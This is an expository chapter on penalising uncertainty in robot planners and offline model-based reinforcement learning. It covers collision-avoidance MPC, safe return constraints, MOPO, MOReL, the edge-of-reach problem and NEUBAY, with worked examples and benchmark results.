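A planner that compares routes by predicted reward can also penalize unfamiliar ones. The usual framework is model-predictive control (MPC), which in its simplest form chooses from a fixed list of action sequences. At each step, the robot predicts the outcome of every sequence, calculates each one's cost, and carries out only the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost. It then takes new sensor readings and repeats the comparison. Frequent replanning lets it correct small errors before they grow.

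Two early designs added an uncertainty term to this cost. One made a robot slow down when its predictions were uncertain, and the other made it steer toward where its predictions were more certain.

### Slowing down when uncertain

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles from experience has to hit some of them first, and a collision at full speed can wreck it. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, set out to make those first collisions slow ones. Their planner chose among 190 straight flights at various angles and speeds for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, or among 49 curved paths for a radio-controlled car. A network took the camera image and a planned sequence and produced a number $f$. The sigmoid function $L(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$ then converted $f$ into the probability of a collision in the next one to two seconds.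 An ensemble with dropout supplied many values of $f$ for the same sequence, and the planner combined them into a cautious estimate:

$$\tilde P = L\big(\text{mean}(f)+\lambda_{\text{std}}\,\text{std}(f)\big).$$

The full cost of a sequence with speed $v$ is

$$C = C_{\text{task}}+\tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,v^2 ,$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the robot is from doing its job, such as flying at a set speed.

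Suppose the living-room robot should travel at 1 metre per second and its task cost is the shortfall from that speed. It can travel at 0, 0.3 or 1 metre per second. The networks' outputs have a mean of −3 at every speed, $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ is 1 and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ is 4.

| Standard deviation of $f$ | $\tilde P$ | Cost of standing still | Cost at 0.3 m/s | Cost at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
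| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.73 | **0.32** |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | **0.84** | 1.52 |
| 6 | 0.95 | **1.00** | 1.04 | 3.80 |

The mean alone would give a collision probability of 0.05 in every row, and the robot would always drive at full speed. With the uncertainty term, it slows down in the second row and stops in the third.

Kahn and colleagues take the standard deviation before applying the sigmoid because the sigmoid shrinks differences between very low values, and between very high ones. Suppose half the networks produce −12 and the other half −4. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.00001 and 0.02, which both make the route look safe, and adding two standard deviations to their mean gives only 0.03. But the raw outputs have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, so with $\lambda_{\text{std}}=2$ the formula gives $L(0)=0.5$.

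In simulation, the quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to that speed by the end of training but crashed at high speed along the way. Adding the term made its crashes slower, but larger weights on the term also slowed learning, and with the largest weights the quadrotor never reached the best performance.

Any extra penalty on speed might have had the same effect, even if the networks' disagreement carried no information. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced task performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer but substantially reduced performance. At that value the sigmoid is nearly 1 for any plausible mean, so the planner penalizes speed equally everywhere. Raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ without an uncertainty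 term did not make training safer either. These comparisons are good evidence that disagreement carried information about the surroundings, although they cover only one simulated obstacle.

The real quadrotor had to fly round an obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. A human pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. Over five repetitions, a weight of 2 led to substantially fewer collisions than a weight of 0, especially at higher speeds, but the drone took longer to improve and its final performance was worse. The car had a target speed of 1.2 metres per second and no human to take over. With a weight of 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with a weight of 0, and by the end both versions completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision. The 13% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only two repetitions of about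 15 minutes' driving each.

This design lets a robot leave its training distribution at speeds low enough that collisions do little damage. The collisions then become training data. The living-room robot might creep across the polished strip by the window instead of going round it.

### Steering away from uncertainty

Slowing down isn't always safe, for example on a motorway or when someone is trying to get in the way. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore left speed out of the uncertainty term when they adapted Kahn and colleagues' design to a vehicle among pedestrians. Their planner chooses among 11 headings. Five networks with 20 dropout passes each give 100 estimates of the collision probability $P$ for each heading, which takes about 32 milliseconds per decision. The cost is

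$$C = 200\,\text{Var}(P)+25\,\text{mean}(P)+2\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal.

Suppose the direct heading has a mean collision probability of 0.10 with a variance of 0.04, and reaches the goal in 5 seconds. A wide turn has a mean of 0.12 with a variance of 0.005, and takes 7 seconds. Without the variance term, the costs are 12.5 and 17, so the vehicle goes straight. The variance term raises the costs to 20.5 and 18, so the vehicle takes the wide turn, which has a slightly higher predicted risk but less variation between the networks' predictions.

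The same weights can produce bad choices. If all the networks predict a certain collision, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0, so the heading's cost is 25 plus travel time. If half of them predict a certain collision and half predict none, the collision term is 12.5 and the variance term is 50, for a cost of 62.5 plus travel time. Given only these two options and similar travel times, the planner would choose the certain collision. Kahn and colleagues' formula avoids this because $\tilde P$ can never exceed 1, so uncertainty can't raise a route's collision cost above that of a certain crash at the same speed.

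Another drawback of leaving out speed is that the variance term has no effect on the choice when all 11 headings are equally uncertain, because it adds the same amount to every cost. A robot with the speed-dependent cost would slow down in that situation.

A heavy penalty on uncertainty also discourages an agent from trying the actions it most needs to learn about. Lütjens and colleagues therefore started the variance weight at −50,000, which rewards uncertain actions, and raised it steadily to 200 during training. They tested this with a static obstacle between the agent and its goal. When the obstacle was close, a constant weight produced a policy that collided in 80% of runs, while the rising weight produced a better policy. When the obstacle was further away, both policies avoided nearly all collisions. A negative weight makes sense in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but on a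 real drone it would encourage the crashes that Kahn and colleagues wanted to prevent.

Lütjens and colleagues then tested the trained agent with faulty observations of a moving obstacle. The uncertainty in the table is the sum of the variances for all the headings.

| Observations | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with no variance term |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
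| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Each observation dropped with 20% probability | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four tests, but the variance term did not always help more when uncertainty rose more. Uncertainty was second highest with dropped observations, yet the agent collided about as often with the term as without it. It did take longer to reach its goal without the term.

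All four tests interfere with the sensors and leave the obstacle's behaviour unchanged. In another test, an agent that had trained with cooperative pedestrians met some who would not make way. The paper uses this kind of danger to motivate the method, but uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, so the networks may already have been trained on similar behaviour. They also suspect that dropout made the networks overconfident. Without a significant rise in uncertainty, the variance term did little to make the planner leave such pedestrians more room.

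### A guaranteed way back

With either cost, a large enough gain in speed or time can outweigh the penalty for uncertainty. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) uses a constraint instead. Every action must leave the system a way back to a set of states where a backup controller can keep it safe.

Their planner starts from a known but imperfect physical model and learns its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation for any input. For each plan, the planner computes, step by step, a region that should contain each future state. It accepts the plan only if all these regions lie within the permitted states and the last one lies inside the safe set. Unfamiliar states produce wider regions, which are harder to fit within these limits, so uncertainty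 restricts the planner without a separate penalty. If the planner can't find an acceptable plan at the next step, the system continues with the previous plan, which still ends in the safe set, and then switches to the backup controller.

The guarantee covers the whole run. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never breaks a limit on its states or actions, however long it operates. This is much stronger than a small chance of failure at each step. It depends on several assumptions:

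- The true error $g$ of the physical model stays within a known multiple of the predicted standard deviation, $|\mu-g|\le\beta\sigma$, at all the inputs the planner uses during the run.
- The system is deterministic, and neither the physical model nor its error changes too abruptly from one state to the next.
- The planner knows the current state exactly, or can at least confine it to a known region.
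- The builder supplies the safe set and a working backup controller.

For the living-room robot, standing still on the carpet might meet the last condition.

The first and last assumptions matter most when judging the experiments. Koller and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the value the theory requires can be too conservative. They also designed the backup controller from the true equations of the simulated system, which a builder usually won't have.

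In their main test, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of a rail without dropping it. They compared their planner with "cautious MPC", which also limits the probability of breaking a constraint but does not require a way back. The cost in the table depends on distance from the target in the final episode, averaged over successful runs, and lower is better.

| Steps planned ahead for the task | Failures, cautious MPC | Failures, with a way back | Cost, cautious MPC | Cost, with a way back |
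|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With a short horizon, cautious MPC failed because it didn't account for the longer-term consequences of an action. With a long horizon, it sometimes found no permitted plan and had no fallback. The planner with a way back never failed, and at 15 steps it performed nearly as well as cautious MPC. Each setting had 48 runs (six repetitions of eight episodes), so zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

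The length of the plan for returning to the safe set also matters. In a separate experiment, Koller and colleagues had the planner explore the dynamics of a pendulum, and return plans of four steps worked best. With one step, the planner could barely leave the safe set. With five, so much uncertainty accumulated over the plan that the planner explored too cautiously.

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reduces the prior knowledge needed by replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks trained on data from a safe controller. The method accepts a plan only if every network predicts that it will stay within the limits and end in the safe set. It broke constraints far less often than comparable reinforcement-learning methods, but reached zero violations only when a rough model of the system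 was added.

These methods guarantee a return to safe states, which may not be the most familiar ones. MPC with a Lyapunov density model directly constrains familiarity over a long horizon.

### Uncertainty costs with world models

Much recent work uses world models in place of dedicated collision predictors. Many planners search for new action sequences instead of choosing from a fixed list. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples sequences at random, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward. Other planners follow the gradient of the predicted reward to improve a sequence step by step.

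The uncertainty term has become more general as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical version that measures how much an ensemble disagrees about the next latent state. With its default weights, the planner maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,[\,r_t-5\,c_t-u_t\,],$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ a safety cost and $u_t$ the variance between the ensemble's predictions. This works for any task, because the ensemble predicts the next state and not just collisions.

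*Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) applied this kind of planning to a physical robot using camera images. The robot started with a model trained on existing data and improved it with new attempts. Throughout, the planner balanced predicted return against ensemble uncertainty. New data reduce disagreement within the ensemble, so the penalty shrinks even if its weight stays the same. After 20 attempts, the robot reached high success rates on both familiar and new tasks. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also applies a penalty when planning with a model trained on a fixed dataset, but bases it on the variance of the ensemble's predicted total returns.

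*Dream-MPC*, which plans over short horizons with gradients, uses disagreement about future reward. For estimates $\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M$ from an ensemble, its score is

$$u=\text{mean}(\hat q)\cdot\text{std}(\hat q),$$

and the planner subtracts $0.01\,u$ at each step. Multiplying by the mean adapts the penalty to the scale of rewards in each task. It also means that the estimates should be positive, because with a negative mean the planner would treat disagreement as an advantage.

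The penalty made little difference to agents that were already trained. *Dream-MPC* reports a score of 531 on a simulated humanoid running task with the penalty and 524 without it, a gap much smaller than the variation between training runs. On a button-pressing task, the success rate was 0.67 with the penalty and 1.00 without. The paper attributes the small benefit to accurate reward estimates in BMPC, the system that supplied these agents. But adding the penalty to TD-MPC2, an earlier system that tends to overestimate future reward, reduced performance in all three groups of tasks, even though the penalty is meant to counter overestimation. The penalty was more useful when the planner also collected the training data.

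Planners can also stop predicting when the ensemble disagrees. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the largest difference between any two models' predictions and cuts a simulated trajectory short when that difference exceeds a threshold. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, planning without this cut-off performed worse than using the original policy alone.

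Another approach is to extend the training data to cover unfamiliar plans instead of discouraging them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly retrains the world model on corrected versions of the trajectories its planner produces. This resembles DAgger, except that it improves the model instead of the policy.

Some planners for rough terrain still closely resemble the early designs. *ProTrav* (2026) sets the cost of each stretch of ground to its estimated mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. That corresponds to 95% confidence if the costs follow a bell curve, but they generally don't, so the 95% is only nominal. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) gives a four-legged robot's planner a map of learned epistemic uncertainty instead of a map of obstacles or rough ground.

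Some uncertainty terms make a planner explore rather than act cautiously. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses disagreement between sampled predictions to encourage exploration, much as Lütjens and colleagues did with a negative weight early in training. Anyone who reuses such a planner should check the sign of its uncertainty term before running it on a robot.

### Signs that the cost is failing

Freezing is the most visible sign of too much caution. In the third row of the speed table above, the planner assigns even a slow roll a higher cost than standing still, so the robot stops. It then collects no new data, so the disagreement stays the same and the robot doesn't move again unless something around it changes. Kahn and colleagues suspect that overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates may explain their real quadrotor's weaker final performance. Another possible explanation is that their method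 had no way to seek out better strategies beyond the planner's own search.

A planner that avoids uncertainty is more likely to take long detours. The living-room robot might keep going around a harmless new rug, even though the mean predicted collision probability on it is low. Logging each part of the cost separately shows whether the uncertainty term causes the detours. The builder can then repeat the constant-caution test by replacing the uncertainty score with a fixed value. If the robot does just as well with the constant, the score adds little useful information.

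*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that model exploitation can arise with any search method. An uncertainty penalty prevents only part of it, because it removes the action sequences on which the networks disagree but leaves those on which they all make the same favourable mistake. These shared mistakes are the most dangerous failure and are harder to detect, because the uncertainty score stays low.

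A larger search is more likely to find an action sequence that every network wrongly rates as excellent. Lütjens and colleagues' planner compared 11 sequences at each decision, and Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor compared 190. The MPPI planner in TD-MPC2 evaluates 512 sequences in each of six rounds, or 3,072 in total. If each sequence had an independent 0.1% chance of being misjudged this way, the chance of finding at least one would be about 1% with 11 sequences, 17% with 190 and 95% with 3,072. Real sequences are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect of search size.

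The clearest warning that a planner is exploiting its model is a growing gap between predicted and true cost. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested CEM and MPPI on published world models. On two tasks, the predicted cost of CEM's plans kept falling as the search continued, while their true cost stopped falling or rose. Restricting actions to the range in the training data removed only some of the misleading plans, since familiar actions can form an unfamiliar sequence. A builder can look for this gap by stopping the search after different numbers of rounds and carrying out each plan in a simulator or a safe test area. If more search lowers the predicted cost but not the true cost, the planner is probably exploiting the model, even if the models in the ensemble agree with each other.

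## Penalising uncertain trajectories while the policy is trained

A planner recalculates its uncertainty penalty at every decision, sometimes for thousands of action sequences. Developers can instead apply the penalty during training, by training the policy inside the learned model and reducing its reward whenever it reaches a state where the model is uncertain. The finished policy is one network that turns an observation into an action in a single pass, so the robot needs neither a planner nor an ensemble.

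In exchange, the builder gives up some control. With a planner, the builder can raise the weight on uncertainty between two crossings, but changing it for a trained policy means training the policy again. The finished policy also has no uncertainty score, so if a child carries the robot into the kitchen, the robot can't detect that the kitchen was missing from its training data and keeps driving.

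### Learning to drive inside a video model

Traffic cameras can record thousands of drivers cheaply, but a half-trained policy cannot safely practise among real cars. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) therefore trained a driving policy entirely from recordings. Cameras on a 30-storey building filmed 45 minutes of traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco, which gave 5,596 car trajectories and about 2 million steps. Each state consisted of a small overhead image centred on one car and that car's position and velocity. Each action was a change in speed and steering angle.

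The training had five steps:

1. A network learned to predict the next state from the last 20 states, the action and a random vector $z$, which stands for whatever the other drivers might do.
2. Henaff and colleagues froze this network and started from a stretch of real traffic. The policy chose an action, the network predicted the next state, the policy chose again, and so on for $T$ steps.
3. At each predicted state $\hat s$, they computed a driving cost $C$, which rises when the car gets close to others or overlaps a lane marking.
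4. They repeated each prediction under several dropout masks with the same $z$, and added up the variances of all the outputs. This sum is the uncertainty cost $U$.
5. They adjusted the policy's weights to reduce the total of both costs, with $\lambda=0.5$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\big].$$

Every part of this sum is differentiable, so the gradient runs back through the predictions to each earlier action. If a lane change at step 1 leads to an uncertain prediction at step 15, training makes that lane change less likely. Checking each action separately cannot account for this later uncertainty. Uncertainty after step $T$ has no effect on training, however, and success rates rose steeply when Henaff and colleagues used longer simulated runs.

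Because all the masks share the same $z$, unpredictable drivers should not raise $U$ much, while gaps in the data should. Predictions also become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, even in ordinary traffic, so Henaff and colleagues subtracted the average uncertainty for each prediction length, divided the result by the usual spread for that length, and set negative values to zero.

They tested the policies on held-out recordings. The policy controlled one car, while the others replayed their recorded paths. Those cars did not react to the controlled car, which probably made collisions more likely than on a real road. A run succeeded if the controlled car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

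| How the car chose its actions | Success rate | Mean distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 100% | 209 |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% | 87 |
| Copying drivers one step at a time | 7.3% | 74 |
| Trained in the model, no uncertainty cost | 0% | 12 |
| Trained in the model to match recorded trajectories | 63.7% | 157 |
| Trained in the model with the uncertainty cost | 69.1% | 162 |
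| The same, with the best random model | 74.8% | 171 |

The three rows above the last use a version of the model without $z$. Without the uncertainty cost, the policy did worse than leaving the controls untouched. In a separate comparison, it exploited the model's errors to reach a predicted driving cost of 0.05, against 0.13 for the policy with the uncertainty cost, but its uncertainty was 1,081 against 0.4.

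Matching recorded trajectories worked almost as well as the uncertainty cost without using a dropout score, so much of the benefit may come from staying near the data by any means. However, matching requires recordings of good drivers, and with the random model it succeeded in only 4.6% of runs. Dropout variance had been a poor detector in the tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues. It may have worked here because training needs only a score that falls as the car returns towards familiar traffic, not one that separates familiar from unfamiliar states at a fixed limit.

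The policy could also lower its driving cost by slowing down, because the required distance to other cars grows with speed. In early versions, it slowed down excessively and sped up only when another car came close. Henaff and colleagues blocked the part of the gradient that led to this behaviour.

### A lower bound on the true return

That method doesn't determine the right value of $\lambda$. Work on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset, offers a way to derive one. When an agent can still collect data, designers often raise the estimated value of unfamiliar actions so that it tries them. An offline agent can't learn from such attempts, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the opposite rule, pessimism, as a design principle. A pessimistic algorithm lowers each value estimate in proportion to how uncertain that estimate is.

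*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy in a learned model with the pessimistic reward $r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's error. If that estimate is valid, a policy's return in the penalised model is a lower bound on its true return.

To see why, imagine that the policy runs for $j$ steps in the model and then continues in the real room. With $j=0$ this gives the true return $\eta(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows it approaches the model's return $\hat\eta(\pi)$. Increasing $j$ by one replaces a single real step with a modelled one. This changes the return only if the two lead to next states of different value. Adding up the changes gives

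$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}G(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Here $\hat T$ is the model, $T$ the real dynamics, and $V^\pi(s')$ the true return the policy would collect from $s'$ onwards.

Nobody knows $V^\pi$, but it has limits. If each reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $V^\pi$ lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So $G$ can be no larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as that distance everywhere, then

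$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the return in the penalised model. A policy that scores well there must score at least as well in reality.

Suppose the living-room robot earns at most 1 point per step and $\gamma=0.9$, so $\lambda=9$. On the carpet, the model's error is at most 0.01, and the penalty is 0.09 points per step. On the polished strip by the window, the error could be 0.4, which makes the penalty 3.6 points per step, more than the robot can earn in three steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ rises to 99 and even the carpet's small error cancels nearly the whole reward, so the bound still holds but is too loose to be much use.

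Yu and colleagues call $u$ an *admissible* error estimator if it never falls below the true error. Their argument depends on $u$ being admissible, but they acknowledge that their practical estimator is not guaranteed to be. It uses five networks, each of which predicts a next state and a spread around it, and takes the largest predicted spread. That spread includes the environment's own randomness, so the estimator would penalise the robot for crossing the worn carpet. The predicted spread is also a network output, so it could be wrong far from the data. The builder therefore has to choose $\lambda$ by experiment. Yu and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 5 on their main benchmark.

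They also prove that, with an admissible estimator and perfect optimisation, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ge\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)$$

for every policy $\pi$, where $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along that policy's simulated trajectories. The person who drove the robot stayed where the model is accurate, so their $\varepsilon_u$ should be small, and the trained policy should do little worse than they did.

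This guarantee concerns reward and does not ensure that the agent stays within the data. Yu and colleagues wanted their agent to leave the data when the expected gain was worth the risk.

### A halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a boundary between *known* and *unknown* state-action pairs. A pair is known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, and unknown otherwise. In the model, any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. In practice, the method compares the predictions of four dynamics models and labels a pair unknown if any two differ by more than a threshold.

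Suppose rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $\kappa=R$. If the model has the right distribution of starting states, then a policy's return in the model with HALT exceeds its true return by at most $2\gamma R\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this bound is 0.18, while returns can range from $-10$ to 10. The error limit $\alpha$ has to hold only for known pairs, so a very large model error in an unvisited corner of the room no longer loosens the bound, provided the detector classifies that corner as unknown.

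The two methods can rank the same routes differently. Suppose the robot can reach the far door in three steps by crossing the polished strip. Suppose also that both methods use the same unfamiliarity score $u$ and do not discount rewards, with $\lambda=1$ for MOPO and a threshold of 3 and $\kappa=10$ for MOReL.

| Step | Predicted reward | $u$ | Reward under MOPO | Reward under MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
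| Across the carpet | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Over the strip | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| To the door | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −10 |
| Total | 12 | | 7.8 | −8 |

MOReL's deduction comes one step late, because the robot enters HALT after acting on the strip and never reaches the door. Suppose a familiar detour, also of three steps, earns 6 points with an uncertainty score of 0.1 per step. Its value is 5.7 under MOPO and 6 under MOReL. A policy trained with MOPO would cross the strip, and one trained with MOReL would take the detour.

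Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This helps the robot only if it can get off the strip again.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version of HALT. It ends simulated runs when they enter unfamiliar regions and gives zero reward from then on. This deters the agent if it would otherwise have earned positive rewards. But if the robot lost a point for every second of driving, ending the run in an unfamiliar region would score better than driving a long familiar route, so the designer needs to check the sign of the ordinary rewards first.

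### What the experiments found

The usual benchmark for both methods is D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that includes simulated bodies learning to run or hop. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Kidambi and colleagues compared their results with those reported for MOPO and CQL, which uses no dynamics model and lowers the value it assigns to actions outside the data. The averages below use their 2020 scores and cover four datasets per body.

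| Body | MOReL | MOPO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| All twelve datasets | 64.4 | 36.6 | 54.9 |

These results do not show whether a boundary works better than a penalty. MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah datasets and MOReL on all eight others. In a 2025 comparison on version 2 of the datasets, MOPO averages 70.3 and CQL 61.6, the reverse of their earlier order. Differences in data, implementation and tuning evidently affect the scores a great deal.

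Tests with and without each safeguard are more informative. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the HalfCheetah running and changed the reward so that it also had to jump, which none of the recordings was meant to teach. The best recorded run earned 1,809 points under the new reward. The trained policy averaged 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, and the results without it varied enormously between training runs. On an ordinary HalfCheetah dataset, the penalty made almost no difference, with the policy scoring 6,406 points with it and 6,409 without. So the penalty mattered most when the task required the agent to go beyond its data.

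An agent trained with a penalty based on the model's true error, which is available only in a simulator, scored 3,819 points on the jumping task. This was about the same as with the estimated penalty, so the estimate was good enough on this task, even without a guarantee.

The penalty did not stop the agent from straying too far from its training data. The data came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle. At 45 degrees the ant earned 2,571 points, not far below the best recorded run. Its score fell to 841 at 60 degrees and to −503 at 90 degrees, where the best recorded run would have earned 839.

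One D4RL result also conflicts with the theoretical expectation that the policy should do little worse than the people or programs that produced the data. On the Hopper dataset that includes expert runs, MOPO scored 23.7, while simply copying the data scored 111.9. The copying policy presumably stays where the model is accurate, so MOPO should normally have scored close to 111.9. Either the error estimate was invalid or too large along those runs, or training failed to find the best policy in the penalised model.

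Kidambi and colleagues tested their safeguard by removing HALT. The policies trained without it often matched earlier offline methods, but on three of the four bodies their performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, learning was steadier, and the model's predicted return never rose substantially above the true return.

The quality of the data limited what pessimism could achieve. MOReL scored 3,663 points with the ant when it learned from one million steps by a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 when it learned from an equally large dataset of random actions. A pessimistic robot can choose better among the things its driver did, but it is unlikely to find a good route that the driver never came near.

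### Which penalties track real error

The lower bound requires a score that reflects model error. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several candidate scores with the true error in simulated Hopper runs. The variance of an ensemble's predictions tracked the true error most closely. This supports using variance, the simplest choice, over the more specialised penalties in earlier methods, including MOPO's use of the largest predicted spread.

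Lu and colleagues also found that the uncertainty scores correlated better with error in the dynamics than with distance from the training data. This is useful for someone who wants high reward, because the bound depends on error. It is less useful for an evaluator who has to confirm that an agent stays in distribution, because a low penalty during training may mean that the model extrapolated with low uncertainty, and perhaps correctly, to a part of the room that the driver never visited.

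### Errors at the edge of short simulations

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims et al., 2024) questions whether these penalties work for the stated reason. Sims and colleagues gave existing offline methods a perfect model, with no errors to exploit, and all of the methods failed.

The problem lies in how these methods estimate value. They simulate only a few steps at a time from recorded states, to limit the build-up of model error. MOPO used one or five steps on D4RL. A value network estimates the return after the simulation stops, and training moves the value of each state towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. Some states can appear only at the end of a simulation. Training uses their estimated values to update the states before them, but never corrects those estimates because no simulation continues from them.

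Suppose a corner behind the sofa is five steps from the nearest recorded position, and each simulation lasts five steps. The corner's true value is 1, but the value network estimates it at 8. With no reward along the way and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimated value of the route at the start is $0.9^5\times 8\approx 4.7$, compared with a true value of 0.6. If the best familiar route is worth 3, the policy learns to head for the corner, even if the dynamics model predicted every wheel turn correctly.

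An uncertainty penalty usually hides this problem, because the ensemble tends to disagree about states that are hard to reach from the data. As the dynamics model improves, the disagreement shrinks and the penalty gives less protection. Sims and colleagues conclude that existing methods had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident. Their method, RAVL, deals with these states directly and doesn't need to estimate uncertainty in the dynamics.

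MOPO's lower bound is still mathematically correct, but it assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy in the penalised model, which a value network trained on very short simulations may not do. A better world model can therefore make a penalised training method worse. Anyone who upgrades the model should repeat the tests and compare the estimated values with returns from complete runs.

### Training without pessimism

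In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty and illustrate why with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data cover only that machine, so an ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second is much better. Their agent instead trains across many plausible versions of the second machine, some good and some bad, and learns to try the second machine a few times and then keep to whichever pays more.

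The NEUBAY algorithm extends this idea to robots. It trains 100 dynamics models and picks one at random for each simulated run. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt to the model used in each run and later to the real environment. Training maximises the average return over the models, without a penalty for uncertainty.

Without a penalty, the algorithm relies on long simulations to protect against inflated values. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated value at the end of a simulation has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256, so an error in it matters much less. NEUBAY still stops a simulation when ensemble disagreement exceeds a limit, which is the highest disagreement found in the dataset. Stopping carries no penalty, unlike entering MOReL's HALT state. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit to the 90th percentile, which made simulations much shorter, the average score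 on the running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The values had become far too high, as expected from the edge-of-reach argument.

The table compares NEUBAY with the best competing method that uses pessimism. For the last two benchmarks, the comparison covers only methods with a dynamics model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
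| NeoRL running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. It did best with poor data or reasonably varied data, and worst with narrow data from fairly good policies, such as data from a household robot with one careful driver.

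Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY left its D4RL average almost unchanged, at 79.8 or 80.4 depending on the weight, while a large one reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one Hopper dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the ant maze every penalty lowered the score. The best weight also varied between tasks, and Ni and colleagues chose settings by testing policies in the true environment, as is usual. A builder who can't run such tests should expect lower scores from either kind of method.

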